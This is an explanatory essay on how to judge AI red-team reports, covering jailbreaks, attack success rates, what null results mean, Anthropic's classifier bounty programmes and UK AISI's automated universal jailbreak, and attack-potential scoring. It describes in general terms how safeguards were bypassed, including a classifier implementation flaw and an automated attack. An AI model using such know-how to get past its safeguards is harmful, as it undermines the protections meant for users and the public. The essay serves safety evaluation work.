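# Judging the quality of a red-team exercise from its report

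## Red-team exercises and why their reports are hard to judge

A red-team exercise is a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by acting as an adversary would. Armies and software companies have long run such exercises, and developers of large AI models now use them to look for dangerous behaviour before and after release. The exercise usually ends in a report of what the testers attacked, what they tried and what they found. Regulators, customers and outside researchers often have only this report when deciding how much to believe. They can easily credit a flaw that the testers found, but how much they can learn from a report of few or no flaws depends on how well the testers searched.

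*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces red-teaming to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The name comes from the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. By the early 1970s the Air Force had people breaking into computer systems to see whether it could trust those systems. Companies later hired some of the hackers they had feared, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported security bugs. In computer security, unlike a penetration test, a red-team exercise examines staff and procedures as well as machines. AI developers adopted the name for a narrower task. According to Singh and colleagues, the most common form of AI red-teaming is prompting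 a model repeatedly, adapting to its replies, until it produces something it should not.

### An invented exercise

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a company is about to release a chemistry tutor, a chatbot built on a large language model. The company doesn't want the tutor to help anyone make a poison, so it hires four testers for two weeks.

The target is the specific version of the model that the testers attack, with its settings and safeguards. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The tutor has two. It was trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a filter checks each answer before the student sees it. If the company swaps the filter a month later, the testers' findings describe a version that is no longer sold.

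The company and the testers also agree on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Here the attacker is one adult with no training in chemistry, an ordinary paid account and a few weeks of free evenings. That choice limits what the exercise can show, because it leaves out a thief who copies the model and runs it without the filter, or an honest student who stumbles on a dangerous answer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives an example from office software. Testers may trick an AI assistant into emailing out confidential files and still know little about whether it could destroy digital infrastructure on its own.

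The testers write 40 requests that the tutor should refuse. On the first day, it refuses them all. On the third, one tester disguises a single request so that the tutor answers it in full. This is a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In the second week, a colleague finds a disguise that works on 34 of the 40 requests. A jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain is called a universal jailbreak. It is much more serious, because an attacker who learns it can get answers to nearly any harmful request in that domain.

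A judge, who may be a person but is often another language model, now has to decide which of the 34 answers count. A chemist reads them and rejects ten as confident nonsense. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or of goals that count as successful. It is 85 percent of goals if every answer counts, 60 percent of goals if only the 24 that the chemist accepted count, and 3 percent if the team divides those 24 by the 800 attempts it made. All three figures are accurate, but a reader learns very little from any one of them without knowing the counting rule.

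### Strong safeguards or an ignorant model

The tutor's safeguards failed on the ten requests that got nonsense answers, since they let an answer through. Only the model's poor ability in chemistry prevented harm. Testing whether safeguards hold is different from capability elicitation, the testers' term for finding out what a model can do without safeguards.

Suppose the tutor had given nothing useful on any of the forty requests. Perhaps the safeguards are good, or perhaps the model knows no dangerous chemistry and the safeguards would be easy to get past, in which case the tutor is safe until the company upgrades the model. The developer can find out fairly easily by running the same requests on a copy with the safeguards off. If the unguarded copy answers well and the guarded one does not, the safeguards are blocking the useful answers. For this reason, CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop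 it held in December 2024, suggests that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version. A tester who wants to know what a model can do, but works on the guarded version, may make the opposite mistake and take refusals for inability.

Official documents don't always separate testing a model's capabilities from testing its safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, treats evaluating safeguards as a task alongside evaluating capabilities, and lists red-teaming as one source of evidence about safeguards. But in a description of its methods published under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, the same body defined red-teaming a model as having experts "test its capabilities and break model safeguards", which covers both jobs. CSET notes that people often use "red-teaming"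 and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Readers therefore can't tell which job the testers did just from seeing "red-teaming" on a report's cover.

### Three claims and what each needs

A report may claim that a flaw exists, that one system is safer than another, or that no serious flaw remains. Evidence that proves the first claim may give almost no support to the last.

One transcript is enough to show that a flaw exists, provided that the report identifies the target, someone else can repeat the result, and a competent judge agrees the output is harmful. The testers' skill hardly matters, because a working jailbreak proves the flaw exists no matter who found it. People can still disagree about how serious the flaw is. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, relay the criticism that jailbreak research tends to ignore other ways of getting the same content,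 such as a web search.

A claim that one system is safer than another is harder to support, because both systems must face the same requests from attackers of equal skill with equal time, using attacks that suit each system equally well, and one judge must apply the same rule to all the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, states the general condition in its title. The test set-up can affect the results almost as much as the system does. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacker and method the same but varying the attacker's instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the model shifted them by about 1.31. These estimates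 rest on three types of harm and five models, so their exact ratio deserves little weight. But if one company tested for psychological harm and another for physical harm, the gap between their published rates may be due nearly as much to the type of harm as to the models.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same team tests a series of systems. According to Computer Weekly, the AI Security Institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours on later generations of models. That is decent evidence of progress, though its strength depends on whether the testers were as skilled and persistent each time.

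The claim that no serious flaw remains is the hardest to support, and no transcript can establish it. A report has to argue that the testers would have found such a flaw because they were skilled enough, had enough time, used attacks suited to the target and looked in the places that matter. The claim is also unlikely to begin with, since the institute's testers found some way around every system they examined. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, though people often treat the result as a guarantee.

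In 1974 the US Air Force published an analysis of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. The testers found significant vulnerabilities. They also planted a backdoor in the development system and confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. A Honeywell press release nevertheless announced that the Air Force had found some problems, that all the fixes were in place, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. Karger and Schell (2002) call the release false in *Thirty Years Later*, a retrospective on their evaluation. They had concluded that Multics needed restructuring before anyone used it in an environment open to professional attackers.

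### Two reports with the same ending

Two different reports on the chemistry tutor could each be a page long and end with the words "no serious issues found".

In one exercise, an engineer at the company spent an afternoon running 200 prompts copied from a public collection of jailbreaks, and the model refused all of them. The collection was two years old, and the model's developers had very likely trained against it. Nobody checked whether the prompts still worked on any model.

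In the other exercise, six people, two of them chemists and none employed by the company, worked for five weeks. They first tried their methods on an unguarded copy of the model to confirm that the methods could work. They then studied the filter, wrote attacks for it and revised the ones that failed. They obtained a few harmless fragments and nothing an attacker could use.

A reader learns almost nothing from the afternoon of testing, because almost any tutor would have passed. The five weeks of testing are real evidence, because they had a fair chance of exposing a serious flaw. The higher that chance, the more informative a null result (a report that the exercise found no flaw of the kind it sought). But if all six testers worked in English and through the chat window, the exercise provides no evidence about how the tutor handles requests in Hindi or files that students upload.

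The two reports look alike. The one on the engineer's afternoon may even look better, because a careful team lists its partial results, its doubts and the attacks it had no time to try, while the engineer has nothing to list. A reader who prefers the cleaner report will therefore choose the weaker exercise. A company with a weak exercise also has the least reason to publish the details that would distinguish the two (hours, skills, methods and the check on the unguarded copy).

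### What real reports have looked like

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest early evidence on actual practice. Its background was a US executive order of October 2023 that defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." but did not specify who should take part, with what resources, or how to document the results. The survey examined 104 research papers and six exercises for which some information was public, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

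The six had little in common beyond the name. Some testers looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security. More often, testers were asked to find anything "harmful", and those with little time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the developers described six or seven months of work before release. The research papers were just as mixed. The survey found the same label used for people typing prompts by hand, models attacking other models, automated searches and tampering with training data.

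Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one led to the publication of a full set of attacks, which numbered 38,961. None came with a complete account of its cost. All six found problems and none led a developer to withhold a model, but outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming had no agreed scope, structure or reporting rules, and they drafted a bank of questions for future teams to answer. They still saw some value in the practice, because in every case it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. They used the phrase "security theater" to criticise the habit of offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about a model's safety.

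The survey acknowledges that it covers only what companies had made public. Some of the exercises may have been far better than their reports suggest, which matters a lot for judging how safe the models were but doesn't help a reader who has only the report.

Most later work repeats the diagnosis. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming still "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Sinha and colleagues criticize implicit threat models and unclear reporting procedures, and Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, write that the choices behind such tests are rarely documented. Both papers rely on earlier literature for the point, and Sinha and Feffer worked on the 2024 survey themselves, so the agreement is only partly independent. The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, which also reviewed 228 exercises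 and methods, provides newer evidence. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some teams published their instructions in full, while others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Working separately, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* and describe reporting as still inconsistent in 2026.

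## What it means when a red team finds nothing

People who cite a null result as a sign of safety assume, usually without saying so, that the search would probably have found a serious flaw if there were one, and conclude from the testers finding none that there probably is none. Readers can usually accept that the testers found nothing. The assumption is harder to accept, and it concerns the testers and their methods as much as the system. The five-week team that tested the chemistry tutor could defend it, unlike the engineer who had one afternoon.

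### How far a null result should move a reader

When a red team looks for a flaw and doesn't find it, the conclusion depends on p, the probability before the exercise that the flaw exists, and on the detection probability d, the chance that the exercise would have found the flaw if it existed.

Suppose that red teams test 100 chatbots, half of which have a universal jailbreak, and that each test has a 90 percent chance of finding a jailbreak that is there. The teams find 45 of the 50 and miss 5. They also find nothing in the 50 sound chatbots. Of the 55 null results, 5 come from flawed chatbots, so a reader holding one of these reports should put the chance of a flaw at about 9 percent. In general, the probability that the flaw exists after a null result is

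p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of systems that have a flaw the testers miss, and the denominator adds the share that don't have the flaw. This is Bayes' theorem, assuming testers never report a flaw that isn't there. If d is only 0.3, the teams miss 35 flawed chatbots, so 35 of the 85 null results are misleading and the chance of a flaw after a null result is still about 41 percent. At d = 0 the formula gives p, because a test that cannot find the flaw provides no evidence about whether it exists.

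An even chance is a generous starting point for today's chatbots. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a 100 percent success rate against frontier systems. A reader who takes that record seriously might set p at 0.95, which would make the same null results much less reassuring.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a null result, d = 0.3 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
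|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 93% | 66% | 16% |

With a record like that, even a very good search leaves real doubt about whether a flaw exists. It can still support the weaker claim that any flaw is hard to find, which testers can express as a lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend. Reports rarely give d. Testers can estimate it by planting known flaws and counting how many they find, but readers usually have to judge it from the description of the search.

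### How good testers miss a flaw

To report a flaw, testers have to look where it is, use an attack that works on it and have a judge who recognises the success. If each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, then d, the chance of reporting a flaw that exists, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If the flaw had a 50 percent chance of existing before the exercise, finding nothing lowers that only to 33 percent. Because d depends on all three steps, a reader impressed by one strong point, such as a famous team, can easily overestimate it.

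Suppose the five-week team on the chemistry tutor were experts in rewording requests, and the tutor's filter screened text well but didn't check uploaded images. The team's hours would look impressive, but a sixth week of rewording would hardly raise the chance of finding the flaw. The same can happen with automated attacks. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, warn that weak attack algorithms may give defenders false confidence by wrongly suggesting that no vulnerabilities exist.

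A narrow scope is harder to notice, because the report may be accurate about what the testers sought. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an external bounty exercise of over 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Within days the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said the government had given verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in a codebase. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the government's report, said this was not a bypass, because repairing code is ordinary defensive work. Even if the government was right, its finding is compatible with the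 null result, because the bounty exercise concerned universal jailbreaks.

A red team may find nothing because its judge missed the attacks that succeeded. Suppose the tutor's testers use a language model as the judge, and it refuses to assess the most dangerous answers and records them as failed attacks. The testers lose those successes and may also abandon a method that was working.

If the company adds a filter or retrains the model after a good search finds nothing, some of the original uncertainty returns. How much depends on the change, so a reader who doesn't know what changed can't tell how much of the old result still applies.

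### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to put an upper limit on a success rate when every trial has failed. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability u, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for u gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials with no successes, one can be 95 percent confident that the underlying rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting the Canadian statistician Hanley, who had published it in 1983. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without complications can say that the complication rate is probably no higher than 1 percent, but should not assume that the technique is safe.

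The rule ignores anything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using that knowledge, partly because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have been observed. They also warn that a deliberately cautious upper bound may backfire when used in further calculations. For a red team, this prior knowledge includes the long record of systems that have been broken.

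A more serious problem is that the bound applies only if future attacks resemble those already tried, as the surgeon's next patient resembles the last 300. If the engineer testing the tutor tries 300 prompts from a public collection and all fail, the 1 percent bound covers further prompts from that collection, but not kinds of attack missing from it. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, notes that the trials must also be independent, with a constant chance of success. Three hundred variations on one failed idea are closer to one trial than to 300. The chance of success also isn't constant if the attacker uses each failure to choose a better next attempt.

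Even where the rule holds, a small success rate may not be reassuring. If the true rate is 1 percent per attempt, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If that success is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse it.

### Anthropic's bounty exercise

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have been through several large red-team exercises, with enough published detail to check the argument against what happened later. The classifiers are separate models that read a user's request and the chatbot's answer and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

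Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a two-month exercise on a prototype. They invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it got the model to answer. From usage logs and a survey of testers, the researchers estimate that the exercise took 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 submitted reports counted as answering all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

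That was a serious search, and its null result deserves some weight. But the result is narrower than "no universal jailbreak" suggests. Nine reports contained substantive answers to at least seven of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Since a universal jailbreak need only work on most requests, those nine would seem to qualify. Sharma and colleagues reply that the high scores were misleading because testers had mostly exploited the scoring system, using long answers or harmless-sounding rewordings that scored points without giving usable instructions. No report had more than five answers with the full detail of an unguarded model's. The reply is fair, but it suggests testers spent some of those 4,720 hours trying to beat the scoring instead of the safeguard. Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have shown concerning gaps.

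One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They set the report aside because the classifier itself had worked. That makes sense in research on classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the error, so for a reader who wants to know whether the whole system was safe, the exercise did find a serious flaw.

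The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In their tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of automated attacks that asked about chemical weapons. The human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype.

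### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats, but these figures include only people who passed at least one question. Altogether, 13,960 people spent over 10,000 hours on the demonstration.

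The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which ran the bounty platform, reports that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. If the demonstration had ended on day five, Anthropic would have had another null result to report, even though the system had the same flaw.

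The demonstration does not necessarily refute the bounty exercise, because the targets and conditions differed. In the demonstration, an automated judge gave participants immediate feedback, while bounty testers could usually resubmit a report only once. Anthropic points out that real attackers would lack such a judge, and that the company would normally update its classifiers as attacks came in. The judge also made mistakes, refusing to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on one question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of all submissions, and most of the affected users tried again, so these errors probably had little effect on the results.

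The results of the two exercises are also compatible. For the bounty exercise, the rule of three applied to people gives an upper bound of 3/183, so at most about 1.6 percent of similar testers would find a universal jailbreak with similar effort. In the demonstration, one of 339 participants (0.3 percent) found one. If each tester of the prototype had had that same chance, there would still have been a 58 percent chance that all 183 found nothing, which puts d at only 42 percent. Counting by hours instead of people raises d to about 72 percent. Both estimates are very rough because they rest on a single success against a different version. They do suggest, though, that a red team can spend "thousands of hours" and still have a substantial chance of missing the flaw.

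Later accounts mix up the two exercises. A summary that Anthropic published in January 2026 mentions a bug bounty on the first generation "in which one universal jailbreak was found". That result matches the demonstration, not the two-month exercise.

### The successor systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports human testing of four designs, again with eight questions. The first was the team's own implementation of the older design. The second was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. The third was a cheaper two-stage version, in which a small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth, the final production version, replaces the small classifier with a probe that monitors the chatbot's internal activity.

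| Target | Size of search | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty exercise | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | None, after setting aside one report |
| Public demonstration | 339 counted participants, about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Older design, retested | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty exercise, but outside experts found some |
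| Production version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,736 hours | None |

An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, presents more than 560,000 queries without a universal jailbreak as a demonstration that the two-stage version provides protection. By the rule of three, the success rate should be below about one in 190,000 attempts. But according to a footnote in the full paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound may well have been correct for the kind of attempts that bounty testers made, but the experts made a different kind.

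The production version has the best record of the four. Its testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets more than five of the eight questions answered at half detail, and it took 30 hours to find. But they made only 198,000 attempts, the fewest of the four. The retest of the older design produced four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce none about 32 percent of the time, so the lack of a universal jailbreak alone doesn't show that the new system is stronger than the old one. However, Cunningham and colleagues had raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and given testers practice questions with marking guides, which probably made each attempt more effective. The new design is probably stronger, since it addresses weaknesses that testers had found in the old one, but the evidence for this is weaker than the total hours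 of testing suggest.

### Why null results age

Testers can search only with the methods they have, and attackers keep inventing new ones. A null result can therefore lose its value even if the target hasn't changed. An exercise that was likely to find every flaw attackers could exploit at the time may have had little chance of finding the flaws they could exploit a year later.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, describes the attack as the first automated one to succeed against them. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind and that the result would have met the standard of its bounty programme. A reader who had relied on the earlier human testing would have had no warning, because none of the testers had the method.

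The attack doesn't overturn every earlier result. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that were guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic didn't start testing the production version on live traffic until 1 December, so the attack probably met an earlier design, and the production version's null result may still stand. The old null results may also hold for some time against less skilled people, whom Anthropic mainly designed the classifiers to stop. UK AISI's researchers needed months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with their help. But those results will hold only until someone turns the method into a tool that a novice can run, which is one reason UK AISI withheld some of the details.

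Testers sometimes know that a null result is unlikely to hold for long. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that thousands of hours of testing by governments, outside organisations and its own staff had not yet produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that Anthropic acknowledged early progress by UK AISI towards one, and quotes a security researcher's warning that such claims describe a single moment. That progress is probably more useful to a reader than the number of hours, because it suggests that skilled testers still had ideas to try when their time ran out.

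## The testers' time, skill, access and independence

The effort spent on a red-team exercise includes the testers' time, skill, queries, computing power, money and access to the target. Readers estimating the exercise's detection probability usually start with hours because they are easy to compare, but a team with plenty of time, or of any other single resource, can still search badly.

### What the usual figures tell a reader

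Person-hours, the total time all the testers worked, limit how much they could have tried. This figure is often a rough estimate, as it was for Anthropic's bounty exercise. An hour spent learning the interface also adds as much to the total as an hour spent attacking.

The length of the testing period shows whether the testers had time to learn from failure, build tools and try better ideas. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they often find only the obvious weaknesses. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. A long testing period can also be misleading, because testers may work for only a few days in six months, and the developer may change the model during that time.

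More testers bring more ideas, languages and habits, provided they don't all know the same tricks. Headcounts are easy to inflate. Anthropic's public demonstration had 13,960 participants, or 339 counting only those who passed at least one question.

Expertise probably matters most, and the word "experts" describes it poorly. A tester has to get past the model's filters and then judge whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense, and a chemist or a skilled jailbreaker may be able to do only one of these. In OpenAI's experience, as models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge the answers and more effort to get past the safeguards (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). Even testers with the same qualifications differ, so a job title is weak evidence of skill. Reports could be more exact by following the example of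 a European standard for cybersecurity evaluations of fixed length, which defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work in each task (summarised in iTeh Standards, 2022, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*).

A query count shows how many attempts the testers made, but not how many different approaches they tried. In the test of Anthropic's production classifiers, the testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or one every half-minute. That is too fast to come up with a new idea each time, so most of these attempts were probably variations on earlier ones. The amount of compute (processing power) used in an automated search has the same weakness as a measure, since a random search and an expert-guided one can use the same amount.

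Incentives affect what testers look for and when they give up. A $15,000 prize is worth an average of $150 to a tester who puts the chance of winning at 1 percent, and that doesn't buy much of an expert's time. If the company pays only for universal jailbreaks, testers have little reason to write up anything narrower. Salaried testers can spend a week on an unlikely idea, though they lose nothing if it fails.

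### A hundred hours, spent two ways

Suppose the company behind the chemistry tutor hires 100 novices to do one hour of testing each. It also hires two experts, who each work five hours a day for ten working days. Neither group finds a universal jailbreak, and both reports can truthfully give the effort as 100 person-hours.

If the interface takes 20 minutes to learn, the novices spend 33 of their 100 hours learning it, and the experts spend 40 minutes in total. The groups differ more in what they could find. Suppose the tutor's flaw takes about 20 hours to exploit, because a tester must first work out what the filter catches and then build an attack around it. Each novice has only an hour, so their probability of detecting the flaw is close to zero, and hiring another thousand would barely change it. Each expert has time for two serious attempts.

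The novices are better at finding flaws that only varied inputs reveal, such as one that appears only when a student mixes Hindi and English. Two experts who speak only English might never try that. If each novice has a 3 percent chance of finding such a flaw within the hour, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Which null result is worth more depends partly on the threat model. The tutor's assumed attacker is an untrained adult with perhaps 40 hours of free evenings. The novices have the same skill but a fortieth of the time, so their result is weak evidence of safety even against an amateur. It would be more useful to a company worried about accidental harm to ordinary students.

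Experts also have to decide how to divide their hours. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practising red-teamer, gives an example from cybersecurity, where a team can either study one type of attack in depth and learn nothing about whether the model would help to build a phishing site, or sample many types and explore none of them well. A team that has 100 hours to test 20 kinds of harm can spend only five hours on each, on average.

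### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Computer security has a formal method for combining time with skill and access. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. Its evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points to rate its attack potential, which is roughly what someone would need to carry it out. The values below come from *CEM:2022* (Common Criteria, 2022), the current methodology on the scheme's website (Common Criteria, *Publications*). ISO (2026) published a new edition of the corresponding international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, in May.

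| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
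| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the time taken to notice the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Knowledge is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity depends mainly on how long the attacker needs access. Less than a day counts as easy, less than a month as moderate, and a month or more as difficult. Specialised equipment includes substantial attack software that the attacker has to write.

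A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer chooses the level of attacker that the product should withstand. If the evaluators find a workable attack that needs no more than that level, the product fails.

Suppose specialists write a program that learns to get requests past the tutor's filter. The example loosely follows UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, and the ratings are illustrative.

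| Factor | Specialists develop the attack | Another expert reproduces it | A novice uses a finished tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months, 10 | One month, 4 | One day, 0 |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Expert, 6 | Layman, 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public, 0 | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate, 4 | Moderate, 4 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 4 | Specialised, 4 | Standard, 0 |
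| Total | 24, High | 18, Moderate | 1, Basic |

Because elapsed time includes discovery, the evaluators would score the new attack at 24. If the specialists had needed four months instead of three, the score would be 27 and the tutor would pass at the highest level. But once someone publishes the tool, a novice can use it to break the tutor in a day.

Smartcard evaluators deal with part of this problem by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. But they then add the two scores because, according to Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), both phases make up the complete attack. The smartcard method gives up to 6 points for the time to find an attack and up to 10 for the time to repeat it (GlobalPlatform, 2026). That weighting suits jailbreaks better than the general table does, but a reader would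 learn more from two separate scores. How much the second score matters depends on how quickly the company can repair the filter. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often hard to update, while connected devices often get regular patches. A chatbot is more like a connected device in this respect.

### Whether it makes sense to add the points

Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology. It also notes that the factors aren't independent, since expertise can substitute for time. Adding the values does allow for that substitution, so an attack that takes an expert a week scores 1 + 6 = 7, the same as one that takes a layman two months.

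The way the points trade skill against time is hard to defend, though. An expert's 6 points count for about the same amount of work, a little under two months, whether the attack is short or long. More plausibly, skill shortens work in proportion to its length, and a layman couldn't carry out some attacks even with unlimited time. The points for time aren't logarithmic, since going from one day to one week, a sevenfold increase, adds one point, while going from one month to two adds three. If all the points were logarithms, adding them would multiply the underlying quantities, and an expert who worked ten times as fast would save nine-tenths of the time on any attack.

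A sum would mislead much more if someone used it to rate a red team, which isn't its purpose. Two experts in the same field with two weeks, their own attack software, moderate access and only public information would score 2 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 16 points in the table. Suppose the tutor has a flaw that a proficient person could exploit in a day after learning one restricted detail of the filter. That attack scores 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7. The experts have more than twice the points the attack requires, but they may well miss it because they lack that detail. Their null result covers an attack only if they had enough of each factor it requires, so a reader should compare the factors one by one.

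Common Criteria evaluators are less exposed to this problem because they usually know more than the attacker. At the highest level, they receive the product's design documents and implementation. They must also report their testing approach, configuration, depth and results so that others can judge the effort.

The table needs work before anyone can rely on it for AI. BSI's proposal for a new standard, *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, argues that evaluators can't apply the table to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It suggests describing attacks by the processor time and number of queries they need, and by how much of the model the attacker can see. To show how much material evaluators face, it counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software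 flaw. The proposed table is mainly for image recognition, and ISO lists the standard as under development. The working group responsible, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has also started a project on evaluating AI functions more generally.

Even with the present table, people can disagree about a score. In the methodology's own worked example, a layman with easy access guesses a passcode in about 42 hours. The text gives this 1 point, although the table seems to give 2, one for the time and one for the access.

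### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to a model. Testers with no special access can use only the released product. With black-box access, they can query the model before release but can't look inside it. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets testers see all the model's internal activity and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because testers can work through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices.

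The paper combines these depths with the information that testers receive to form three access levels.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model before release, read its written reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch filters off | Hidden instructions, list of safeguards, filter performance, topics covered in training |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, see word probabilities and filter responses, change how the model picks words | Also the methods of the developer's own tests and the settings used in operation |
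| AL3 | Also see and change internal activity, train with any objective, examine the filters directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |

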